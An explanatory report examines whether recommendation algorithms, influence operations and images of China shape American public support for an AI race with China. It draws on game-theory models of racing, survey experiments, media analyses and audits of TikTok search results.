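# Curated images of rival nations and public support for AI arms racing

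## How images of a rival could lead to support for an AI race

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and politicians often describe the relationship as a race. President Donald Trump has declared that the US is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Most people in either country know the other mainly through screens. *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) found that 28% of Americans called China an enemy in January 2026, down from 42% two years earlier. In June, 36% thought China was ahead in AI and 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It isn't obvious how seeing China as less hostile but ahead in AI affects how much Americans want to beat it.

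The race narrative is the story that countries are competing for AI dominance and one of them must win, so slowing down or sharing control means losing. It predates today's chatbots. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) argued that constant comparison between China, the US and Europe had made the fear of being inferior an essential motive for AI research, and that race thinking makes precaution and cooperation less likely whether or not the race is real. The paper gave no measurements to support this argument. More specifically, people now worry that what the public sees of a rival country online strengthens the narrative, which then pushes governments to race.

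### Four links

That worry is really four claims in a row, and each has to hold for the next to matter.

1. Exposure: people see content that makes the rival look strong, hostile or both.
2. Perception: the content changes how dangerous they think the rival is.
3. Racing: people who see more danger want their own country to push ahead on AI, even at some cost to safety or cooperation.
4. Policy: that public support makes governments race, or stops them from agreeing to slow down.

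Some of the content is curated, meaning that a recommendation or search algorithm chooses which posts and videos a user sees. Some comes from influence operations, organised efforts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them. A growing share is synthetic, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI generates. The exposure claim fails if little of this material reaches anyone. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, collected thousands of pro-China videos on TikTok and found that even the popular ones appear rarely compared with non-political material. The claim also fails, though this is harder to see, if the people who see such videos sought them out because they already agreed.

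Curated images may not change how people see a rival, or the change may fade within a week. They can also backfire. When Incerti and colleagues showed Americans clips from Chinese state media, favourability towards China fell slightly. A backfire could still increase support for an AI race, because a campaign meant to make China look good would add to the sense of threat.

The racing claim has a gap, because fear of Chinese AI and support for a race do not always go together. Someone who fears Chinese AI may want a treaty more than faster American AI development. Someone else may want the United States to be first for the sake of jobs or national pride and hardly think about China.

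Governments can ignore public opinion or lead it. The public may be repeating a race narrative that it first heard from its leaders, in which case leaders are shaping opinion rather than responding to it. Leaders can also build public support for restraint. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that most of the justifications they tested made concessions in a territorial dispute more popular.

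### Capability and intent

Threat perception, meaning how dangerous people think another country is, depends on how strong or advanced they think it is (perceived capability) and how hostile they think it is (perceived intent). British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but hardly any Americans worry about them because they don't expect Britain to fire them. A hostile country with no means of doing harm isn't much of a threat either.

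A single piece of content can move the two parts in opposite directions. Someone who watches a video of Shenzhen's lit towers and quiet electric traffic at night may conclude that China is ahead, but also that it seems pleasant and not particularly hostile.

Incerti and colleagues provide related evidence from an experiment with about 8,600 Americans. They built a copy of the TikTok app and randomly assigned each person four minutes of clips by pro-China influencers, clips from state media or unrelated clips. The influencer clips that most improved China's image tended to show modern cities, high-speed trains and electric cars. Among people who had to watch to the end, the influencer clips raised agreement that China is a world leader in technology by 0.29 points on the survey's scale and lowered agreement that China is an enemy of the United States by 0.26. Among people free to skip, the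 first effect was 0.24 and the second was 0.08, which is too small to distinguish confidently from chance. The 0.26 drop was also not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing many outcomes. These results are averages over a mix of clips, so they don't show the effect of any single video.

Videos that admire China may not have a single effect on how threatening it looks. They could increase support for an AI race if people back one because they hate being behind, but they could calm people who back one because they fear an enemy.

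### Why racing can be a mistake even for a country that wants to win

Game theory is the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses it to model two states that could each try to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Each state either holds back or races. The payoffs below come from that paper, with country names added. Only their order and the rough gaps between them matter.

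| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| United States races | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the US gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing, so it should hold back. If China races, the US gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it should race. China faces the same payoffs. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, and each country races only because it expects the other to.

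The better choice therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do. Suppose the US thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which equals 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 50%. Images of China can affect this choice because a public or government that comes to see China as hostile lowers its estimate of p, and below the threshold racing becomes the better choice. If the Chinese reason the same way about Americans, both countries race and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 10 each.

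Katzke and Futerman's argument helps explain why winning alone would be worth only 2. They start from the assumption that makes people want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, a rival about to lose has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. A system strong enough to overpower a great power's army would also be deadly if its owner lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. The few people in charge of it at home would hold the same advantage over their fellow citizens.

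Others dispute the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It defines each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone loses security at once, while the danger from badly controlled AI lies in the future. Changing the lone winner's payoff from 2 to 12 in the table above produces this game. Racing then yields 12 rather than 10 against a restrained rival and 1 rather than 0 against a racing one, so p no longer matters. Reassuring images of the rival would be useless, because a country would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Much of the disagreement about AI racing is about whether the lone winner's payoff is nearer 2 or 12, which surveys of voters cannot settle.

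Beliefs about a rival can determine whether a government joins an AI race, even when everyone agrees that racing is risky. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the US does not, and it considers that outcome equally bad. It races because 10% is less than 20%. If it had put the chance of China building one at 5%, it would have held back.

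*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models both capability and intent in more detail. Two states choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends partly on their capability gap and partly on how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, a measure that includes their hostility. A race is the only stable outcome mainly when the states are close in capability and neither greatly fears an uncontrolled system. A stable pause is possible under more conditions when the states are less hostile or fear the technology more. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on what they perceive, so a rival that only seems to be catching up can have the same effect as one that is.

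People do seem to play this way, at least for small stakes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose each round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% would make players more careful, but it did not. In an unplanned analysis of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The participants were individuals in an online game, so the results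 may not carry over to governments, or to voters, who never make the move themselves.

### How large the effect could be

The effect of images shrinks at each step from perceived threat to support for racing. Suppose 1,000 people see the same content, and it raises the share who see the rival as a threat by 5 percentage points, or 50 people. If coming to see a threat raises support for racing by 30 points among those 50, that adds 15 supporters, or 1.5 points across the whole group (0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015).

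That calculation assumes that everyone saw the content. If only one person in five did, the effect on the public falls to 0.3 points. It also assumes that the content works only by changing people's sense of threat, though a video might also make people want faster AI development because they envy the rival's trains. The last two assumptions are that the effect lasts until people are surveyed and that no opposing content cancels it.

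The 30-point figure is the assumption most likely to be wrong. It has to be the effect on the people whose views the content changed, but polls usually measure the difference in support between everyone who sees a threat and everyone who doesn't. If the true effect on those 50 people is 10 points, the total effect is half a point.

Effects of this size are hard to detect directly. An experiment would need about 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-percentage-point shift in an opinion that divides the public evenly, at the usual standard of significance. Incerti and colleagues had half that number in their entire study. Testing the links one at a time is more realistic, but the estimates must then be multiplied together, so an error in any one of them carries through to the result.

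### What each kind of study can show

A feed audit records what a platform shows. Researchers either log what appears on test accounts or ask real users to donate their viewing data. Incerti and colleagues searched TikTok for "#China" using ten new accounts launched from large American cities. New accounts have no viewing history to affect the results, but this also makes them a poor guide to the feed of someone who has used the app for years. Audits provide evidence about exposure but do not measure whether the content persuades viewers.

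The best tool for measuring persuasion is the survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups see different content or wording before answering the same questions. Random choice gives each group about the same mix of hawks, doves and people who weren't paying attention, so a difference in answers that is too large for chance must come from the content. The weakness is realism. People usually answer minutes after watching, and Incerti and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects they found last. Forced viewing also tends to exaggerate the content's effect, as the shrinking "enemy" result suggests.

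A correlation shows only that two things go together. In the Pew surveys, Americans aged 50 and over are nearly twice as likely as younger adults to call China an enemy, and older Americans are also much keener on the US leading in AI. Fear of China might make people want the US to lead, growing up during the Cold War might produce both attitudes, or people who care about being first might come to see whoever is close behind them as an enemy. Correlations are easy to measure and cover whole populations, and they can rule out a theory when the pattern it predicts is missing.

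A forced-choice poll question makes people pick between two goals, such as safety rules and a lead over China. Pew Research Center instead asked how important it is for the US to lead, and a person can rate that highly while valuing safety just as much. A forced choice shows which goal people would give up if the two conflicted, but it also builds in the assumption that they do conflict, which is part of the race narrative. A respondent who thinks careful development is the way to stay ahead cannot give that answer.

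## Three views of where the race story gets its strength

People who study the race narrative disagree about where it gets its strength. In the inflated-threat view, American companies and officials have exaggerated the Chinese threat, often because they benefit from doing so. In the hidden-threat view, the threat is real, and Chinese-owned apps and covert accounts stop Americans from seeing it. In the leader-driven view, leaders and firms drive the race, and what the public sees of China makes little difference.

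The three views can overlap. A company can exaggerate a real threat, and a government can run influence operations that hardly anyone notices. The disagreement is mostly about which of these matters enough to affect what governments do.

### How the story spread

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 4,000 articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs ran between 2012 and 2019. They looked for descriptions of AI as a race between governments or companies, from an "arms race" to a "battle for talent". The number of articles using such language grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most writers used it only to explain the state of the world. The Americans who most often used it to demand a change of policy came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

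CSET later widened the search to more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and compared four ways of talking about AI: competition, killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Competition was the most common, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. Outlets for general readers had converged on it, while specialist foreign-policy outlets had become more varied. Yet more than 95% of the articles used none of the four, since a lot of AI coverage is financial reporting. If competition made up half of the rest throughout, as it did in 2020, it appeared in at most about one article in forty. Both counts stop before ChatGPT came out, so they are weak evidence of what people read now.

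The version in which China is the opponent dates mostly from 2017. That year China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In November Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, told a security summit that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. His forecast is the earliest entry in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline by the AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control of large technology companies. Kerry McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* cites a count by Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding, who found fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" from before 2016 and more than 50,000 by late 2018. Google's totals are rough, but that probably doesn't explain all of the rise.

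Washington then based policy on the story. The fullest account is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from Transformer, a publication that covers AI politics. Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Schmidt as chair. In 2021 the commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT appeared a month later, senior officials began to take seriously the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as good as people at most mental work, was close and would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage.

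Trump kept the slogan but reversed much of the policy. Biden's officials had hoped to win by keeping chips out of China. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own, and he defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Trump himself still talks about winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a declaration by Trump that the New York Times reported in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

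If the race story can justify both selling chips and refusing to sell them, it may have little influence on policy. But officials can also agree on a danger and disagree about the remedy, as people do with many real threats.

### The inflated-threat view

The argument that the threat is partly manufactured runs roughly like this:

1. China is not trying to win the race that Americans describe.
2. American companies gain when politicians believe that it is.
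3. Those companies have pushed the story hard, especially when regulation was close.
4. The story can come true, because Chinese leaders hear it as well.

The claim about China rests on Beijing's policy documents and spending. Transformer points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through existing industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government commits only to "explore development paths" for general AI. It has not pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are not yet in place. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The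 three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

This is good evidence about declared policy. It is weaker evidence about what Chinese companies want, since the heads of several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they are pursuing AGI. It also cannot rule out a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues are careful to say only that China is not obviously behaving "at any rate in public" as if it wants to get to superintelligence first.

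The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how American AI companies gain when politicians treat AI as a contest between nations. The companies can ask for government money and present any call for accountability as harm to the national interest. Eventually they look too strategically important to be allowed to fail. In a paper now in the record of an April 2025 House hearing, the AI Now Institute (2025) says it raised the issue in 2019, when it found that the loudest promoters of the race were in the technology industry and the defence establishment.

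The timing fits that account. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. In September 2021 twelve former security officials wrote that antitrust bills in Congress would help China. According to the AI Now Institute's timeline, news came out a week later that the twelve had ties to large technology companies. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a state AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, a policy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook adverts about the race.

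According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission on the White House's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every request the company made, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that Google made a similar case in its submission, describing a global competition that policy decisions would settle. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman described a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" to American intelligence officials and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

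There is some evidence that the story passes from companies to politicians. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Industry witnesses first linked American values to unrestricted AI development, and several senators then did the same. This does not show that the witnesses changed anyone's mind, because some senators may already have held that view and been glad to hear it from an expert.

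The race story could be true even if companies profit from it, just as house fires are real even though smoke alarm makers profit from the fear of them. Companies' interests also differ. The AI Now Institute itself notes that limits on chip exports, which the race story helped to justify, closed off a large market and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy. This makes it less likely that companies invented the race purely for profit.

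McInerney asks instead why Americans find the story so easy to believe. *Yellow Techno-Peril* traces it to two older sets of ideas. One is the political scientist Samuel Huntington's theory of a "clash of civilisations". Huntington predicted in 1993 that conflict after the Cold War would set whole cultures against each other, and that it would be hard to settle because people cannot change what they are. McInerney finds the same reasoning in talk about AI. Craig Smith, who hosted the national security commission's podcast, traced China's advantage partly to Confucius and to a public that accepts control with "docility". In 2023 an American general said that his country's military AI would be more ethical because the United States is a "Judeo-Christian society". This reasoning leaves little point in negotiating, because it treats the two countries as different in essence.

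The other source is the Yellow Peril, an old European and American fear that Asians would overrun the West. In the 1980s this fear focused on Japan, whose carmakers were taking business from Detroit. Japan was an ally and a democracy, but its success still frightened Americans, which complicates the view that threat comes from capability combined with hostile intent. On McInerney's account, race helps explain their reaction, so a video of a gleaming Chinese city might alarm some viewers even if nothing in it is hostile.

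McInerney also describes how the fear harmed people. In 1982 two men who blamed Japan for layoffs in the car industry beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death. Between 2018 and 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese espionage, and MIT Technology Review found that 88% of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage.

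McInerney collected the evidence through daily Google alerts in 2022 and 2023 for terms such as "AI arms race", then picked out relevant articles, mostly American ones. Because the search targeted race talk, it shows what the rhetoric is like but not how common it is or whether readers became more afraid. Examples of civilisational language have continued to appear, though. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Sankar told investors that "we are at war with China".

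The last step of the argument is that the race story can be self-fulfilling. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, notes that American companies address their warnings to Washington, but Beijing can read them. If Chinese leaders come to believe that whoever falls behind in AI will be permanently subject to the winner, they could race to catch up, or they could try to stop everyone by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, perhaps by moving against Taiwan. Either reaction would confirm the American warnings. Werner nonetheless agrees that AI is too powerful to let a rival take the lead.

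Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its plan. Sacks reports that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is one remark at one meeting, but it is what we would expect if Werner's argument is right.

People who hold the inflated-threat view have their own interests. The AI Now Institute argues for stricter regulation, and the race story is companies' main argument against it. Transformer discloses that its largest funder also funded CSET and the think tank RAND, both of which the article credits with shaping Biden's chip controls. The sources also overlap. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper, and McInerney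 gathered material for the AI Now Institute's timeline, so they amount to fewer than four separate confirmations. The view also has support outside this group. Contributors to a collection of essays against the race framing from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) include the military historian Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister, Taro Kono.

### The hidden-threat view

People who think the rivalry is real usually begin with what the winner would get. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares the contest to the space race and argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This argument does not require AGI, only that countries tend to stay with the chips, models and rules they adopt early, so that an American or Chinese lead now would be hard to undo later.

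The best evidence for the inflated-threat view is that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about building superintelligence. But spreading AI is how a country wins a contest over whose technology the world uses. Much of the dispute about whether China is "racing" comes from people using the word for both that contest and the race to build superintelligence.

Others rest the case on very powerful AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built such systems first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, added in 2024 that a healthy lead would be good for safety, because the leader could use part of it to make its systems controllable, which a country level with its rival would have no time to do. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China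 would not attack to prevent an American victory and that Washington would use the lead for safety, in which they say the Trump administration has shown little interest. Amodei and Aschenbrenner also have money at stake. Amodei's company sells AI, and Aschenbrenner runs a fund, now worth over $1.5 billion by Transformer's account, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

If the rivalry is real, a public that does not see it is a weakness, and Beijing has a reason to keep the public unaware. *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank, makes this argument about AI. It relies on OpenAI's finding that covert accounts, which OpenAI linked to a Chinese contractor, had been posting that data centres push up Americans' electricity bills.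 FDD sees a pattern, since covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans in 2022 to stir up opposition to rare earth processing plants. It wants Washington to sanction the contractors and the officials who hire them, and to consider tighter export controls.

This threat works by making American AI look bad. The other half of the argument is about making China look good, and its main example is TikTok. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (2025), by psychologists at Rutgers University and the Network Contagion Research Institute, argues that the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades building a propaganda system, partly to win over foreigners with an attractive picture of China. The paper argues that an algorithm suits that purpose better than a newspaper because users cannot see what it left out. The platform does not have to delete videos about Tiananmen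 Square if it can bury them under irrelevant ones. The researchers report that searches on TikTok turned up fewer videos critical of China than the same searches on Instagram and YouTube, which they interpret as a sign of suppression.

The researchers found no evidence that the Party interfered with TikTok directly, and they accept that the company might be acting on its own or that the pattern might be an unintended result of the app's design. Joel Finkelstein, who directs the institute and co-wrote the paper, was less cautious with the journalist Jay Solomon, calling it the first peer-reviewed study to establish that TikTok is "actively manipulating perceptions" of China. People who learn about the research through the press will usually get that version.

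The Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok* makes a similar argument and adds that China's State Council signed an agreement with Douyin, TikTok's sister app inside China, to improve how short videos promote state-owned companies and the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's overseas infrastructure programme. This shows the government using Douyin. For TikTok itself, the paper relies on an earlier hashtag count by the Network Contagion Research Institute, which also produced the Rutgers work, so it adds little independent support to that work.

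The weakest part of the hidden-threat view is its inference that Beijing's attempts to influence Americans succeed. Americans have their own reasons to dislike data centres, and FDD itself notes that politicians in both parties want to limit them because of worries about prices and pollution. A few covert accounts may change nothing when opposition is already widespread, and nobody can tell without figures for how many people saw the posts.

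The accusation is also useful to those who make it. OpenAI, which exposed the accounts, wants data centres built faster. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI regulation with two Chinese scientists in 2026, the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers calling for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda push. Industry groups also had a lot to gain from the White House plan. A list of their endorsements in the American Presidency Project archive includes one that praises Trump for countering China's growing influence over AI.

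### The leader-driven view

Different people have argued for parts of this view, and some of them might not accept the rest. It starts from the observation that the public is not asking for a race. The AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, has argued since 2023 that American voters would rather slow AI down than speed it up. Its polls alone would not settle the matter, because it lobbies for regulation and chooses the questions, but surveys by pollsters with less at stake also show a good deal of worry about AI.

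Talk about the race comes mostly from elites rather than ordinary voters. In the coverage that CSET studied, articles that framed AI as a contest, or in one of the other three ways, named political leaders and technology executives most often. The people in the AI Now timeline are almost all executives, officials, senators and think-tank presidents. John Zaller set out political science's standard account of how such talk affects public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that on subjects far from daily life, people largely take their opinions from politicians and commentators on their own side. If he is right, a poll showing that Americans want to beat China may reflect how much they have absorbed from those politicians and commentators.

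The remaining claim is that outside content changes few minds. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have zero effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. Opinions about China's AI may be easier to shift than party loyalty, because most people have thought about them less, so this finding is more a reason for caution than an estimate of the effect on those opinions. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024) is closer to the subject. The laboratory, which studies online influence, found that states had run campaigns on the app but judged that TikTok was not an effective means of influence on its own. Accounts linked to the Chinese Communist Party had done far more on Facebook and X. DFRLab belongs to the Atlantic Council, whose president warned in 2019 that China was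 pulling ahead in AI, so the judgement comes from an organisation that is concerned about China.

Even the Rutgers researchers' own survey offers some support. Among 1,214 Americans, time spent on TikTok had a correlation of 0.33 with a favourable view of China's human rights record, where 1 is a perfect match. The link fell to 0.134 after the researchers adjusted for age, politics, ethnicity, gender and time on other platforms. The remaining link could be due to the app's influence, or people who already like China may enjoy TikTok more. The researchers say they cannot tell which.

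Timing also favours the leader-driven view. Silver and Clancy recorded a fall in the share of Americans who call China an enemy over the same two years in which the White House declared a race for global dominance and companies spent heavily on adverts about it. A government that was following public opinion is unlikely to have chosen that moment. The comparison is loose, because someone can stop thinking of China as an enemy and still want to beat it.

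A better objection is that politicians respond to how they imagine voters will react. Samm Sacks described it as an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it through. That might work because members of Congress are themselves afraid of China, or because they expect an opponent to call them soft on China at the next election. In the second case, public opinion would strongly influence policy while hardly changing, and an experiment that measured changes in opinion would miss that influence.

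### Four questions on which the views part

The three views make different predictions at each link between what people see and what governments do.

| Question | Inflated-threat view | Hidden-threat view | Leader-driven view |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people see of the rival? | Mostly warnings, in American news, adverts and speeches | Flattering videos on Chinese-owned apps, and covert attacks on American AI | Not much of either |
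| Does it change how dangerous the rival looks? | Yes: China looks stronger and more hostile | Yes: China looks less hostile than it is | A little, and not for long |
| Does a more dangerous rival raise support for racing? | Yes, which is why companies stress the danger | Yes, which is why Beijing hides it | Only weakly, because most people want caution anyway |
| Does public opinion stop governments from cooperating? | Yes, because fear makes a deal look like surrender | No: public complacency and opposition to data centres hold the country back | No: leaders decide for their own reasons |

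The inflated-threat and hidden-threat views could both be right about what people see, since the first is mainly about cable news, adverts and congressional hearings and the second is about apps. An American could watch a senator warn about China over breakfast and then watch twenty videos of Chinese trains on the bus to work. The leader-driven view is the one an audit could weaken, by finding that ordinary users see a lot of this material without looking for it.

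The same result can fit both the hidden-threat and the inflated-threat view of how dangerous the rival looks. Incerti and colleagues found that influencer clips improved China's image, which someone with the hidden-threat view would call a success for Beijing. Someone with the inflated-threat view could point out that the clips also added to the impression that America is falling behind, which the companies' adverts are meant to create.

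The companies and the China hawks both assume that a public frightened of China will support, or at least tolerate, a faster American AI programme. They disagree only about whether the public is currently too frightened or not frightened enough. On the leader-driven view, this shared assumption is wrong. If people who see China as dangerous turned out to be no keener on a race than people who don't, or if they preferred a treaty, then alarming or reassuring the public about China would matter much less than either side believes.

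The question about cooperation is the hardest to test, because governments seldom explain why they did not sign something. Events in 2026 have not clearly favoured any one view. After Sanders's panel with the Chinese scientists, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent posted that the real threat to AI safety was any country other than the United States setting the global standard. Within about a week, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead. On the inflated-threat view, posts like his make such talks harder to defend at home, whereas on the leader-driven view the post was meant for a domestic audience and had little effect on whether the talks would happen.

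## What recommendation algorithms show people about China

Few people go looking for information about China. They mostly see the videos that an app's ranking system picks. If the hidden-threat view is right, TikTok's picks should flatter China or leave out its abuses. The inflated-threat view implies that most of what Americans see about China on other platforms is warnings. Outsiders cannot read TikTok's ranking code, so they audit the videos it recommends.

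### How a feed picks the next video

Engagement means anything users do with a post, such as watching, liking or commenting. Advertisers pay for attention, so platforms favour the posts that they expect to get the most of it. *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs*, the Rutgers study, describes TikTok's scoring from internal documents that the New York Times reported on in 2021. In simplified form, a feed of this kind works like this:

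1. The system cuts millions of videos down to a shortlist, using what this user and similar people have watched before.
2. For each video on the list, it estimates how likely the user is to play it, like it and comment on it, and how long they will watch.
3. It multiplies each estimate by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results to get a score.
4. It shows the videos with the highest scores.
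5. It records what the user does and adjusts its next estimates.

Which clips about China a feed favours depends a lot on how its algorithm weights likes, comments and viewing time. In an invented example, a like is worth 10 points, a comment 30 and each second of viewing 0.05. The system predicts that a user will watch a calm clip of a Chinese high-speed train for 12 seconds, with a 6% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a comment, so the clip scores 0.6 + 0.06 + 0.6 = 1.26. It predicts that the same user will watch an angry clip about Chinese spies for 10 seconds, with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, so that clip scores 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.8. The angry clip ranks higher, even though the user is less likely to like it and will probably stop watching sooner. If the company cuts a comment to 5 points, the train clip ranks higher, by 1.21 to 1.05. A feed can therefore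 tilt towards hostility or praise without anyone at the company having China in mind.

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) cites a study estimating that TikTok picks only 30 to 50% of the videos it shows based on the user's own interests. Users can press a "Not Interested" button, but *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) reports that some complain TikTok keeps recommending the same material.

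### Why hostile posts do well

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden studied 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. An out-group is any group a person doesn't belong to, in this case the other political side. Each additional word about the other side was associated with 67% higher odds that someone would share the post.

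That study measured what people share, not what a ranking system shows them. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the ranking itself in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). They had Twitter users rate both the posts that the company's system picked for them and the latest posts from accounts they followed. The system's picks contained more hostility towards the opposing party, and readers said those posts made them feel worse about that party. Readers did not prefer the political posts that the system picked.

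Both studies are about Republicans and Democrats, so extending their findings to foreign countries is a guess, though the likes in the Rutgers study suggest that the same thing might happen. Videos critical of the Chinese government had on average about four times as many likes as favourable ones on TikTok, nearly eight times as many on Instagram and more than twice as many on YouTube. Criticising a government for detaining people is different from hating an out-group, but a score built from likes and comments does not separate the two. If the algorithms ranked videos only by engagement, critical videos about China should do well on all three platforms.

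### What TikTok returned for sensitive searches

The Rutgers researchers found that videos critical of the Chinese Communist Party did poorly in TikTok's search results. In the first half of July 2024, Danit Finkelstein and colleagues set up 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, all posing as American 16-year-olds. Each account searched for one of four words: "Uyghur", a mostly Muslim minority; "Xinjiang", the region where the Chinese government has held many Uyghurs in camps; "Tibet"; or "Tiananmen", the Beijing square where the army crushed protests in 1989. The researchers aimed to collect the first 300 results for each word on each platform, but TikTok returned only 158 for "Tiananmen". Two analysts independently sorted each video as favourable to the party, critical of it, neutral or irrelevant, and a third settled disagreements.

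Adding the four searches together gives these shares of the 3,435 results:

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable to the Party | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Critical | 8% | 47% | 29% |
| Neutral | 15% | 24% | 29% |
| Irrelevant | 53% | 5% | 10% |

TikTok returned far less criticism than the American platforms, but no more praise, and its critical share was the lowest for all four search terms. Irrelevant videos filled most of the gap. Finkelstein and colleagues connect this pattern to a tactic that Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts documented in China in 2017, in which the government posts large amounts of distracting material instead of arguing with critics.

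A large gap between platforms does not by itself show that anyone is hiding content. For "Uyghur", 84% of Instagram's results were critical, against 19% on YouTube and 11% on TikTok. Instagram and YouTube differ by 65 points even though both are American and neither has a Chinese owner.

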